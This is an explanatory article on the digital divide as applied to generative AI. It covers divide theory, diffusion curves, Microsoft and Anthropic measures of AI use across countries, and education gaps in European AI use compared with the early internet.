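# The digital divide and access to frontier AI

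## The three levels of the digital divide

The digital divide is the gap between people who have access to digital technology and people who lack it. Researchers also use the term for gaps that remain after access has spread, in what people can do with the technology and what they gain from it. The term arose in the United States in the mid-1990s, when it referred to home computers and dial-up internet. In the 2020s researchers began to apply it to generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models mostly run in data centres owned by their developers or the developers' partners, who sell access to them as a service.

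Most of the research sorts these gaps into three levels. The first-level divide is a gap in access, meaning the connection, device, money and permission needed to use a technology. Surveys usually measure it by whether people use the technology at all. The second-level divide is a gap in skills and kinds of use among people who already have access. The third-level divide is a gap in the benefits and harms that people get from using the technology. For example, two students with the same chatbot on the same phone have equal access. If only one of them can tell when the chatbot is wrong, there is a second-level gap between them. If only that student passes the exam as a result, there is also a third-level gap.

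### From access to outcomes

The first measurements came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US government's adviser on telecommunications. American policy had long aimed at "universal service", meaning an affordable telephone for everyone, and by late 1994 about 94% of households had one. NTIA suspected that telephone ownership was becoming the wrong measure of access, so it paid the Census Bureau to ask 54,000 households about computers and modems as well as telephones. NTIA's *Falling Through the Net* (1995) reported that 4.5% of rural households with incomes below $10,000 had a computer. Under a quarter of those had a modem, so roughly one such rural household in a hundred could go online.

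The same survey contained a hint that access was only part of the issue. Some of the groups with the fewest computers used them most enthusiastically. Among urban households with computers, for example, those with eight years of schooling or less were the most likely to take courses online. But a poor household that bought a modem in 1994 was probably unusual, so we can infer little from it about how its neighbours would have used one.

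Three years later the gaps had grown. In NTIA's *Falling Through the Net II* (1998), the gap in computer ownership between households earning $10,000 to $14,999 and those earning $50,000 to $74,999 was 47.7 percentage points, up from 38.2. The report's subtitle was "New Data on the Digital Divide", although van Dijk's *Digital Divide: Impact of Access* (2017) dates the first official use of the term to a year later. The third report in the series, NTIA's *Falling Through the Net: Defining the Digital Divide* (1999), found that more Americans were connected than ever, but that in many instances the divide was wider than the year before.

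The differences between countries were larger still. In *The Worldwide Digital Divide*, the political scientist Pippa Norris (2000) estimated that about 257 million people, or 4% of humanity, used the internet, of whom 2.5 million lived in sub-Saharan Africa. Across the countries in her data, national income per head alone accounted for about 74% of the variation in internet use, measured on a logarithmic scale.

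All of this was first-level research. In *Second-Level Digital Divide*, the sociologist Eszter Hargittai (2002) argued that as a majority of Americans came online, measuring only whether people used the internet had become less informative. She tested what they could do once connected. She recruited a random sample of 54 internet users from a New Jersey county, sat behind them at a computer and asked them to find local cultural events, music to listen to, a comparison of presidential candidates' views on abortion, tax forms and art made by children, with no time limit. Half of the participants found all five, and ten found three or fewer. Only 61% found the political comparison. Among those who found all five, the fastest took two and a half minutes and the slowest took half an hour.

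Younger and more experienced users did better, while men and women performed about equally. The 54 participants all came from one county, so the results cannot give a national estimate. They were also richer and better educated than American internet users in general (40% held a graduate degree), which Hargittai expected would understate the effect of education. In related work, DiMaggio and Hargittai proposed replacing "digital divide" with "digital inequality" and named five ways people who are online can differ: their equipment, their freedom to use it as they like, their skill, the help available to them, and their purposes.

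Between 2005 and 2015, most research on the divide concerned this second level. Van Dijk reports that in later performance tests, men and women did equally well, although the men had rated their own skills higher in questionnaires beforehand. This matters for any survey of AI skills, because self-ratings can differ from measured performance.

Researchers added the third level, outcomes, last. Kwok-Kee Wei and colleagues (2011) distinguished an access divide, a capability divide and an outcome divide. Alexander van Deursen and Ellen Helsper (2015) popularised the name "third-level digital divide" with a Dutch survey in which some groups gained more than others from being online. Outcomes are hard to measure because researchers have to establish both what happened to people and whether the technology caused it, so many studies leave them out. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*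 (2025), a survey of Italian-speaking adults, measures who uses chatbots, how, and with what knowledge, but only sketches what this might imply for outcomes.

### Resources and appropriation theory

The three levels classify the digital divide but don't explain what causes it. To explain the causes, researchers often use the "resources and appropriation theory" of Jan van Dijk, a Dutch communication scholar. He complained that researchers in his field correlated access with age or income without asking why age or income made a difference.

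Van Dijk's theory starts from social positions. Some are personal, such as age, gender, ethnicity and health, and others come from a person's job, education, household and country. In *The Evolution of the Digital Divide* (2012), he follows the sociologist Charles Tilly in treating inequality as a relation between paired groups, such as managers and employees, men and women, or the old and the young. The stronger group tends to take up a new technology first and use the head start to strengthen its position. He gives the example of small boys who take the technical toys while their sisters let them. The boys get the practice, and years later men hold most of the technical jobs.

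Most people belong to stronger groups in some pairs and weaker groups in others. Van Dijk imagines a young Jamaican teacher living in the United Kingdom, single and relatively poor. Her occupation, age and country of residence favour her, but her gender, income and ethnic minority status count against her, as does having nobody in her household to share the cost of a computer. He uses the example only to show how categories overlap, but it can also illustrate the whole sequence.

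The teacher's positions determine her resources. The theory lists five kinds: time, money, mental resources (such as technical ability), social resources (people who can help) and cultural resources (the status that digital media carry in her surroundings). She is short of money but has more social resources, since her colleagues use computers every day.

Resources then affect four kinds of access, which come in order. The first is motivation. The teacher has a reason to want a computer if her school expects digital lesson materials, but in European and American surveys around 2000, half of the people who were offline said they would refuse a connection. The second is physical and material access. The teacher has to pay for the laptop on her own, then for the subscription, the software and eventually the next laptop. Van Dijk stresses that this kind of access is a continuing process because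 new versions keep appearing.

The third kind of access is skills. Some concern the medium, such as operating the computer and navigating the web. Others concern content, such as finding information, communicating and creating something. The teacher learns most of these skills from colleagues rather than from a course, as people generally do. The fourth kind is usage, meaning how often she uses the computer and for how many purposes. She might plan lessons, study for a further qualification and look for a better job, while a neighbour with the same laptop and less schooling uses it mainly for messages and entertainment.

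Usage affects how far a person takes part in work, social life, politics, culture and public services. Suppose the teacher finds a senior post online and gets it. Her new job and income change her position and resources, which makes the next device or skill easier to acquire. If she had stalled at any stage, her better-placed colleagues would have moved further ahead. Because of this feedback, the theory predicts that a divide can reinforce itself.

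The properties of the technology also raise or lower the barriers at each stage. Barriers are higher when devices are complicated or expensive. AI chatbots accept ordinary sentences, so almost anyone who can type can operate one, but judging whether a fluent answer is true may be harder than judging a web page with a visible author.

The evidence is stronger for some links than for others. Researchers have repeatedly found that people with more education and income get access earlier. They have tested the step from usage to participation far less, and the Dutch survey that van Dijk describes as one of the first attempts relied on people's own reports of benefits, such as a job or a lower price found online. Young and highly educated respondents reported more benefits, which fits the theory, but they might have found the jobs anyway. The theory also takes the supply of technology largely as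 given.

### Do the gaps close?

Use of a successful technology tends to follow an S-curve over time. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. A common formula for the share *p* of a group that has adopted by year *t* is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *t*₀ is the year in which half the group has adopted and *k* sets the speed. Now let two groups follow the same curve, with one of them some years behind. The odds of use, *p*/(1 − *p*), in the leading group then stay a fixed multiple of the odds in the lagging group. With a lag that makes the multiple about 7.4, the gap develops like this:

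| Lagging group | Leading group | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 23 | 5.6 |
| 27% | 73% | 46 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 97% | 17 | 1.2 |

The relation between the groups is the same in every row, but the gap in percentage points doubles and then shrinks, while the ratio falls throughout. The two measures can also move in opposite directions in real data. Between 1994 and 1997 the gap in computer ownership between white and Black American households widened from 16.8 to 21.5 percentage points, although NTIA also found that ownership had grown fastest among minority groups. Anyone who claims that a divide is "growing" therefore needs to say which measure they are using.

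An account of the digital divide must also consider how far the technology has spread. DiMaggio and Cohen point out in *Information Inequality and Network Externalities* that without a model of diffusion, nobody can tell whether a given inequality is a long-term problem. In van Dijk's version of the diffusion curve, a country passes two tipping points. At the first, access accelerates and the gap between early adopters and the rest begins to grow. At the second, once a majority has access, the gap begins to narrow.

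The dispute is over what happens after that. Under the normalisation thesis, nearly everyone ends up with access and the gaps between groups close, so the groups' curves level off at the same height. Under the stratification thesis, the gaps remain, because the lagging group's curve may level off lower, or better-placed groups may move on to a newer and more expensive version before the others have caught up with the last one.

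Writers often attribute the first thesis to Norris and the second to van Dijk and Kenneth Hacker. The attribution to Norris is misleading. Her 2001 book *Digital Divide* set out both theses, and its chapter *Understanding the Digital Divide* sorted the debate into optimists, pessimists and sceptics. According to Coppock's (2003) review, *Digital Divide*, she concluded that internet use largely reflected existing patterns of inequality. Van Dijk and Hacker (2003) accepted half of the normalisation thesis. As Watanabe (2026) summarises them in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, they thought that saturation could narrow the gaps in physical access, while gaps in skills and usage were likely to grow.

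That second claim resembles the knowledge gap hypothesis, which Phillip Tichenor, George Donohue and Clarice Olien proposed in 1970. It holds that when mass media put more information into a society, people of higher social and economic status absorb it faster, so the difference in knowledge grows. On this account, the gap can grow even when everyone owns a television, because better educated people still learn more from the news. Van Dijk's "usage gap" extends the idea from what people learn to what they do. Highly educated people used the internet more for work, career and study, while people with less education used it more for entertainment, shopping and messaging. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) leaves open whether a similar pattern will appear with AI, which it says would have long-term economic consequences.

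Each idea yields a prediction that data could contradict.

| Idea | Prediction for a new technology | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | The gap in use may widen at first, then shrinks towards zero as overall use nears 100% | Overall use stops rising while one group remains well below another |
| Stratification of access | Disadvantaged groups level off lower, or trail on each new and dearer version | Groups reach equal use, including of the newest versions |
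| Stratification of skills and use | Gaps among users grow while the gap in access shrinks | Users from different groups become more alike in tested skill and in what they do |
| Knowledge gap | As the supply of information grows, better-educated people learn more from it and pull further ahead | More information leaves the difference in knowledge unchanged or smaller |

Normalisation and stratification of access are hard to tell apart early on, since both allow a wide gap while adoption is rising quickly. Comparing AI with the internet a fixed number of years after launch does not help much because, as Watanabe observes, it mixes the speed of a technology's spread with its inequality at a given level of adoption. He instead compares each country's gap between education groups in generative AI use in 2025 with the gap in internet use there when a similar share of people were online. This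 is a fairer test of whether AI has started out more or less unequal than the internet did, but it cannot show where the adoption curves will flatten.

### Other meanings of "third divide"

The numbering is not standard. Michael Trucano's *AI and the next digital divide in education* (Brookings, 2023) gives a well-known alternative for education. His first divide is between rich people who have technology and poor people who do not, and his second concerns the skills to use it. The third, which he poses as a question, is between the rich, who have technology and people to help them use it, and the poor, who have only the technology. He was thinking of pupils who might get an AI tutor in place of a trained teacher, and of the pandemic, when achievement gaps appeared even in countries where most homes had devices and internet access. Vosloo (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Exacerbating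 the Third Digital Divide in Educational Technology?*, agrees and suggests that the third divide could also mean the gap between countries whose education systems adapt quickly to AI and those whose systems do not.

Zhang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Divide in Undergraduate Education*, use yet another numbering: an access divide (1.0), a literacy divide (2.0) and an "AI divide" (3.0). Their third stage is defined by a new technology rather than a new kind of gap, and it includes its own gaps in access, use and evaluation.

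From here on, "third-level divide" means only the gap in benefits and harms. Trucano's gap is real, but it belongs to the second level. In van Dijk's terms, a helpful teacher is a social resource, and having one affects what pupils can do with AI. Whether they learn more as a result is a third-level question that has to be measured.

### How frontier AI reaches its users

Access to AI is less clear-cut than having a modem was in 1995, because the same company may offer very different services through different channels. The companies that run the models, called providers below, decide who may use them, at what price and within what limits.

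Free apps and websites are the simplest route. Users need a phone or computer, an internet connection and usually an account. Their use is limited, and they often get a weaker model than paying customers do. Such apps can spread without any institution's help or knowledge. Trucano heard that the head of a university in a lower-middle-income Asian country had said ChatGPT was largely theoretical there. A speaker then asked the few hundred students in the hall whether they had ever used it, and all of them raised their hands.

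A subscription, usually monthly, buys higher limits and stronger models. It also requires a means of payment that the provider accepts.

Businesses and programmers often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word, so the bill rises with use. An API customer can send thousands of automated requests an hour, so whether someone uses AI is a poor measure of how much they use.

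Many people encounter AI in software they already have, such as a search engine, an office program or a messaging app. Vosloo had the assistant built into WhatsApp write a short school assignment and then grade it. It did both in under a minute and gave the assignment an A. He notes that this required no teacher training or handing out of devices. People who use AI this way may not report it in a survey, and an employer or software company may have chosen the model for them.

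Finally, some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer cannot switch off a downloaded copy, but the user has to supply the compute (processing power, chiefly from specialised chips). The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a household computer has, so many of their users rent access from a hosting company and still pay by the token.

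## How income and infrastructure limit AI use across countries

Even a free chatbot requires electricity, an internet connection and a device. All three are scarcer in poor countries, and people who lack any one of them cannot use the chatbot.

### Electricity, connections and phones

Of the infrastructure AI use depends on, electricity comes closest to being universal. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives access rates of 98.1% in the Global North and 88.9% in the Global South. These labels are loose. According to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026), Microsoft's North covers wealthy industrial countries such as the United States, South Korea, Japan and New Zealand, and its South covers most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia. The access rates include people whose supply often fails.

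The gap in internet connections is much larger. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that tracks internet use, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, are online in 2026, up from 74% a year earlier (ITU, 2026). In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries, according to the same ITU data as reported by the Xinhua news agency (王, 2026, *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*).

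About 97% of people live within reach of at least a 3G mobile signal, so at least seven in eight of those who are offline could in principle connect. The main obstacles must therefore be the cost of phones and data, a lack of skills, or a lack of interest, which correspond to the first three stages of access in van Dijk's theory.

Connections also differ in quality. 5G networks cover 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones, and ITU's *Facts and Figures 2025* (2025) notes that many low-income countries still rely primarily on 3G. Typed questions and answers use very little data, so 3G is enough for a basic chatbot, but it works poorly for spoken conversation, video and large files. Poorer countries are catching up somewhat. ITU's *The ICT Development Index 2026* (2026), which scores 159 economies on connectivity, records the strongest improvements in low- and lower-middle-income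 economies.

More than 95% of people aged ten and over in high-income countries own a mobile phone, compared with 57% in low-income countries. Not every mobile phone can run a chatbot, so the share of people with a suitable device is lower in both groups.

### How Microsoft estimates AI use

Few countries outside the United States have good surveys of AI use, so international comparisons mostly rely on technology companies' records. The broadest series comes from Microsoft, which estimates the percentage of people aged 15 to 64 in 147 economies who used a generative AI product in a given period. For the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft estimated the world figure at 17.8%. The United Arab Emirates had the highest figure, 70.1%, followed by Singapore with 63.4%. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, ranked 21st with 31.3%. India had 17.6%, Kenya 8.7%, and Cambodia the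 lowest, 5.7%.

These numbers come from records of how people use their Windows computers, which are sent to Microsoft unless the user opts out. In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) exclude people who were active for less than 90 minutes in a month and calculate the percentage of the rest who visited any of 19 AI services, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek.

That gives a rate for Windows users, who are a small minority in many countries. To get from them to the whole working-age population, the researchers estimate how many computers and tablets each country has per person and convert the result into a device factor. The factor runs from 0.1 in the country with the fewest devices to 1 in the best-equipped countries. Phones come in through each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic. If *d* is the desktop usage share and *m* the mobile one, then:

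*d* = (share of Windows users who use AI) × (device factor)

*m* = *d* × (ratio of mobile to desktop traffic)

usage share = *d* + *m* − *d* × *m*

The last term avoids counting people twice if they use AI on both kinds of device.

Suppose that in two countries 30% of Windows users use AI and mobile traffic is 1.5 times desktop traffic. If the first country has a device factor of 0.8, its desktop share is 24%, its mobile share is 36% and its usage share is about 51%. If the second has a device factor of 0.1, its desktop share is 3%, its mobile share is 4.5% and its usage share is about 7%. The estimated usage shares differ sevenfold even though Windows users in both countries are equally likely to use AI.

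The method produces part of the measured link between wealth and AI use. Misra and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.83 between GDP per person and usage share, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Some of that correlation is legitimate, since people without devices can't use AI. But the device factor counts computers and tablets, while in many poor countries people mostly go online by phone. For those countries, the estimate depends largely on the assumption that people divide their AI use between phones and computers in the same way as their general web use. The researchers acknowledge that this is difficult to validate. Their records would also miss people who use AI only through the assistant in WhatsApp.

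Estimates for some countries are uncertain. Misra and colleagues found that China's usage share rose from 8% to 20% in the months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free chatbot in January 2025, yet Microsoft's figure for China in early 2026 is 16.4%. The researchers warn that they receive limited data from China, Russia and Iran. For parts of Europe, where most Windows users opt out, they blend each country's figure with the world average.

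### How much of the gap is the old internet gap?

A country's usage share is the product of two numbers:

usage share = (share of people online) × (share of those online who use AI)

The first number is the old internet gap. The second covers everything that happens after a person gets online. Misra and colleagues published usage shares for the whole population and for the online population, and dividing one by the other gives the share online that their estimates imply. These are the results for five countries in the first half of 2025:

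| Country | Share online | AI use among those online | Usage share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 99% | 45.7% | 45.3% |
| India | 71% | 20.1% | 14.2% |
| Zambia | 34% | 34.1% | 11.7% |
| Thailand | 91% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Cambodia | 61% | 7.5% | 4.6% |

Norway's AI usage share was 3.9 times Zambia's, mostly because a larger share of its people were online. Its share of people online was 2.9 times Zambia's, while its internet users were 1.3 times as likely as Zambia's to use AI. If Zambia matched Norway's share of people online, and the newcomers used AI at the same rate as Zambians already online, its usage share would rise from 11.7% to about 34%, closing two thirds of the gap. If no more Zambians came online but those already online used AI at the Norwegian rate, the share would reach only about 16%.

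Cambodia, by contrast, already has almost twice Zambia's share of people online, and raising that share to Norway's level would increase its AI usage share only from 4.6% to about 7.5%. In Thailand, where nine in ten people are already online, connecting the rest would barely increase AI use. Something else must be limiting use in both countries, and language is one possible cause.

In the 15 least connected countries for which Misra and colleagues had enough data, about 23% of people online used AI, compared with 20% in the other countries. The researchers conclude that the main barrier in the least connected countries is access, since people there use AI once they are online.

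People who are already online in a country like Zambia are probably richer, better educated and more urban than those who are not. Misra and colleagues accept that newcomers to the internet may take up AI more slowly, so the 34% above is closer to a best case.

The other reason is that the method can inflate AI use among people online in very poor countries. Where Microsoft had too few records, the researchers substituted a regional average. Uganda, for example, received the East African figure of 6.4%. Because very few Ugandans are online, this implies that 66% of those who are online use AI, which would put them ahead of Singaporeans. Zambia had enough data for its own estimate, but the device factor can't fall below 0.1, however few computers a country has. This floor pushes up the estimates for the countries with the fewest computers. If Zambia's true rate among people online is lower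 than 34%, the difference in internet access explains less of the gap in AI use between Zambia and Norway.

The same division works for the North and South as a whole. In the first quarter of 2026, the North's AI usage share was 1.79 times the South's. Microsoft puts internet access at 90.1% in the North and 65.7% in the South, a ratio of 1.37, which leaves a ratio of 1.30 for AI use among people who are online. The internet gap therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the difference. This estimate is approximate because the internet figures date from 2024 and cover all ages.

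Differences in basic digital skills explain little of the remaining gap in AI use. Microsoft estimates that 70.1% of people in the Global North and 48.2% in the Global South have these skills, but most of that difference is again because fewer people in the South are online. Among internet users, the shares work out to about 78% and 73%.

### Is the gap between North and South widening?

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (January 2026), subtitled "A Widening Digital Divide", states that during the second half of 2025 AI use rose almost twice as quickly in the North as in the South. This is correct in percentage points, since adoption rose by 1.8 points in the North and 1.0 in the South. But the North started from a higher level, so the two grew at almost the same rate relative to where they started, 7.9% in the North and 7.6% in the South.

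Two more quarters of data have followed. InfoQuest and IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) both give Microsoft's second-quarter 2026 figures, released in September.

| Period | North | South | Gap in points | Ratio | Odds multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 | 1.97 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 | 2.08 |
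| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 | 2.09 |

The gap in percentage points grew by more than a quarter, while the ratio hardly moved. Both are expected early in the spread of a technology. The odds multiple would stay fixed if the South followed the North's S-curve at a constant delay. It has risen slightly, so the North has pulled slightly further ahead. None of the three measures shows the South catching up over the period as a whole.

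By the second quarter of 2026, the South had still not reached the North's early 2025 level of AI use. At its recent pace, it would need over two more years to get there, which would put it about three and a half years behind. That estimate could easily be too high, since growth in the South may accelerate, as it usually does at this stage of an S-curve.

The small rise in the ratio may be due to China. The world averages imply that only about a fifth of working-age people live in Microsoft's North, so China, with nearly a billion working-age people, must be in the South. China's estimated usage share grew by only 0.1 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, when the ratio rose. The usage share in the rest of the South grew by roughly 12% that quarter, about the same as the North's 11%. Microsoft has limited data from China, so it would be unwise to read much into the change.

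The choice of measure also affects which countries appear to be doing well. The ten countries with the largest percentage-point gains in the second half of 2025 all had high incomes. But when Microsoft ranked countries by percentage growth between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, twelve of the top fifteen were in Asia, including Laos and Cambodia. AI use in Laos rose from 6.0% to 7.8%, which is 31% growth but a gain of only 1.8 points. Norway gained 3.3 points over the same period, which is 7% growth.

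Some countries are falling behind the Global North in both percentage-point gains and relative growth. Kenya's usage share rose from 7.8% to 8.7%, a gain of 0.9 points, or about 11%. Over the same period, the Global North's share rose by 4.6 points, or 20%. Zambia's share grew by about 12%, although its internet users appear enthusiastic about AI.

It is too early to say where AI use will level off in any country. In 2025 Misra and colleagues noted that most rich countries had usage shares of 25% to 45% and suggested there might be a ceiling under current conditions. By the second quarter of 2026, Ireland, France and Norway were all close to 50%.

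### How closely does use follow income?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measures use with the Anthropic AI Usage Index, a place's share of Claude use divided by its share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal. A country with 2% of the working-age population but only 1% of Claude use scores 0.5.

In January 2026 Anthropic reported that 1% higher GDP per person was associated with about 0.7% higher Claude use per person, an elasticity of 0.7. At that rate, a country twice as rich as another would be expected to use Claude about 1.6 times as much per person (2 to the power of 0.7), and a country ten times as rich about five times as much.

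Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed Anthropic's published data. Anthropic had fitted one line to the data from 114 countries. Strauss split the countries into three equal groups by income and fitted a line to each.

| Countries | Elasticity | Expected use if income doubles |
|---|---|---|
| All 114 | 0.69 | 1.61 times |
| Low income | 0.76 | 1.69 times |
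| Middle income | 0.44 | 1.36 times |
| High income | 0.63 | 1.55 times |

Income seems to make much less difference among middle-income countries. In *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), Strauss finds that GDP per person explains only about 17% of the variation in Claude use within this group. This figure excludes the Seychelles, whose extraordinarily high score probably comes from people elsewhere routing their traffic through the islands. Strauss concludes that middle-income countries are using AI "beyond what their income predicts", and that governments there could raise use through education, infrastructure and language access without waiting for their countries to get richer.

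Strauss is right that a single line hides a lot of variation, but his data don't fully support some of his conclusions. A flatter line means that richer countries within the group don't use much more AI than poorer ones. It doesn't show that the group as a whole uses more than its income would predict. For that, he would have to compare the group's average level of use with Anthropic's line.

The difference between the groups is also uncertain. Strauss used partial pooling, which lets each group have its own slope but pulls the slopes together when the evidence for a difference is weak. His range for the overall elasticity was then 0.33 to 0.74, which still includes Anthropic's estimate. He says in the longer post that the pooling was very strong, which suggests that the data, with 38 countries in each group, are only weak evidence that the slopes differ.

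It is also unclear that his middle group contains much of the world's population, as he says, because China is missing from the data and India and Indonesia fall into the low-income group.

His broader point, that income leaves much unexplained, has better support, including from Microsoft's figures. Spain and Japan have almost the same GDP per person, about $33,500 and $33,800 in Misra and colleagues' table, but in the first half of 2025 Spain's usage share was 39.7% and Japan's was 16.7%. Jordan, with a GDP per person of about $4,500, had nearly the same usage share as the United States, where GDP per person is more than 18 times higher. Income, connections and devices can't account for patterns like these.

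Income can also affect AI use through the price of the service, and a person with a phone and a connection may still have no credit card. Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's popularity in Africa partly to its free chatbot, which requires no card or subscription, and partly to promotion by Chinese companies such as Huawei. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. If that is right, Anthropic's index will understate AI use in African countries, because it covers only Claude.

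Strauss similarly objects to relying on one company's data. A country may score low on Anthropic's index simply because its people prefer ChatGPT or a local product. The country figures also come mainly from Claude's consumer app and leave out most business use of the API. Work accounts for 46% of use in the app and 74% through the API, so the country figures are a weak guide to how far a country's companies have adopted AI.

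Web traffic covers more of the market but has other problems. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (2024), a World Bank paper by Yan Liu and He Wang, compares countries by website visits. As Misra and colleagues describe it, the paper's ranking divides traffic to ChatGPT's site by the number of internet users. It therefore leaves out differences in internet access between countries, and a few heavy users can raise a small country's score. Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis ranked highest. Microsoft had too little data from Suriname to estimate its usage share and gave it a regional average of 8.3%.

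These sources broadly agree that richer countries use more AI, but they say less about whether the lead is growing. Anthropic found that the concentration of Claude use across countries was essentially unchanged between August and November 2025. Over the same three months, Strauss found median growth rates of 26% among high-income countries, 22% among low-income countries and 14% among middle-income countries. This seems to conflict with his suggestion that middle-income countries might be converging with rich ones, although he stresses that the comparison is not conclusive.

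Anthropic has also reported that the top 20 countries' share of Claude use rose from 45% to 48%. If the same countries were in the top 20 both times, their use grew by about 13% relative to use everywhere else. Claude use therefore became more unequal in relative terms, whereas the gap in Microsoft's data widened mostly in percentage points. Both findings could be right, since Claude may be gaining customers mainly in rich countries while people elsewhere choose free alternatives.

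Even a well-measured gap in AI use would not show that living standards will diverge. The *Financial Times* reported Anthropic's January findings as a warning that rich countries' greater use of AI could deepen inequality. Strauss objects that Anthropic had estimated only how use varies with income. Predicting how use affects income would require knowing how much AI raises productivity in each country. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, had said only that living standards could diverge if the productivity gains appear in the places that adopt early. A country could also use more AI than its neighbour and gain less, for example if its people mostly use chatbots for homework and entertainment while the neighbour's companies use AI to cut their costs.

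## Who uses AI within countries, compared with the early internet

Gaps in AI use within countries can be wider than the gap between the Global North and South, where the North's usage share is about 1.8 times the South's. In the European Union, people who have completed higher education are 2.2 times as likely to use generative AI as people with the least schooling. People aged 16 to 24 are nine times as likely to use it as people aged 65 to 74.

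To tell normalisation from stratification this early, it helps to ask whether the gaps in AI use are smaller than the internet's were at a similar stage and whether they are shrinking.

### Education gaps in Europe

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, first asked about generative AI in its 2025 household survey. According to its *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), 33% of people aged 16 to 74 had used it in the previous three months. In the revised data that Watanabe uses, the share was 49.0% among people with high education (a completed degree or similar), 25.7% among those with medium education (upper secondary school) and 22.3% among those with low education.

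Most of the difference is therefore between graduates and everyone else. The gap between people with medium and low education is probably larger than it looks, because Eurostat classifies people by the highest level they have completed. A 17-year-old heading for university counts as having low education, and 64% of people aged 16 to 24 use generative AI.

Watanabe compares AI with the early internet by finding the year when a country's internet use was closest to its 2025 rate of AI use. He drops the country if no year comes within five percentage points. For both technologies, he then subtracts the rate of use among people with low education from the rate among people with high education, and also divides one rate by the other.

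In Spain, for example, 37.9% of people used generative AI in 2025. Internet use was closest to that level in 2003, when 36.6% of Spaniards were online. That year, 71.2% of people with high education and 14.9% of people with low education used the internet, a gap of 56 percentage points. For generative AI in 2025, the rates were 50.6% and 20.2%, a gap of 30 points. The table adds three less typical countries.

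| Country (internet year) | AI gap in points | Internet gap in points | AI ratio | Internet ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain (2003) | 30 | 56 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| Czechia (2005) | 9 | 47 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Portugal (2007) | 49 | 66 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Romania (2006) | 31 | 64 | 4.1 | 39 |

Watanabe could compare AI with the internet in 16 of 35 countries. The median gap in these countries was 28.6 points for AI and 56.4 points for the internet. The gap in points was smaller for AI in every country except North Macedonia, where the two were almost equal. This favours normalisation, at least for use.

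Most of the EU's population lives outside the 16 countries. The comparison excludes twelve members, including Germany, France, Italy and Poland, because in the first year with usable data their internet use was already more than five percentage points above their 2025 AI use. The result therefore applies to countries where the internet spread relatively late.

Europe also has more graduates than it did twenty years ago, which raises overall use even if the rate within each group stays the same. Suppose 70% of graduates and 15% of everyone else use a technology. Overall use is then 29% in a country where 25% of people are graduates and 37% in one where 40% are. An earlier internet year would therefore be a fairer match for 2025, since fewer people in each group were online then and the gap between the groups in percentage points was probably smaller.

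When Watanabe adjusted the match for the education mix, the median difference between the AI and internet gaps fell from 27.6 points to 11.5. When he instead matched countries on use among people with medium education, it was 10.0 points. These checks cover only seven and eight countries, so part of the fall may come from using a different set of countries. AI still had the smaller gap in nearly all of them.

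School pupils badly distort some of the figures. In Czechia, 47.2% of people with low education used AI, compared with 35.4% of the whole population. Business Forum's *Eurostat* (2026) gives a rate of 78.5% for Czechs aged 16 to 24, so the "low education" figure is probably a poor measure of AI use among adults who left school early. Watanabe therefore repeated the comparison for people aged 25 to 54, which excludes most students. The education gap was smaller for AI than for the early internet in all 12 countries he could match, by a median of 21.7 points.

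The result for ratios is weaker. AI had the smaller ratio in 13 of the 16 countries, but some of the internet ratios are based on very small percentages. Romania's ratio was 39 because only 1.7% of people with low education were online in 2006. When Watanabe removed the five countries that he had matched to their first year of internet data, AI had the smaller ratio in 9 of the remaining 11. If AI's ratio were equally likely to be smaller or larger in each country, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in fifteen.

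Watanabe also checked whether technologies that arrive after the internet always have a smaller gap. He applied the same method to internet banking and found that its ratio was larger than the internet's in 12 of 15 countries, while the gaps in points were about the same. So a later technology does not automatically spread more equally.

Outside the EU, the education gap can look wider. Hegarty, McCosker and colleagues (2025), in *Australia is facing an 'AI divide', new national survey shows*, surveyed more than 5,500 adults in 2024 and found that 62.2% of people with a bachelor's degree had recently used generative AI, compared with 20.6% of those who had not finished high school. This 42-point gap is well above the EU's 27 points, perhaps because a survey of adults leaves out most school pupils. Use also differed by occupation, at 67.9% among professionals and 26.7% among machinery operators.

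In Australia, contrary to the usual pattern, people who speak a language other than English at home were more likely to use AI than people who speak only English (58.1% against 40.5%). Hegarty and colleagues suggest that AI's ability to translate may be one reason. Another could be that many migrants to Australia are young and have degrees.

The Australian sample included people who had never been online, and surveys that miss such people can greatly overestimate AI use. In *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, about 80% of the Italian-speaking respondents had used a chatbot in the past year, but they had volunteered for an online questionnaire and 69% were graduates. Eurostat's figure for Italy is 20%, although it covers only three months.

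### Why AI also resembles the personal computer

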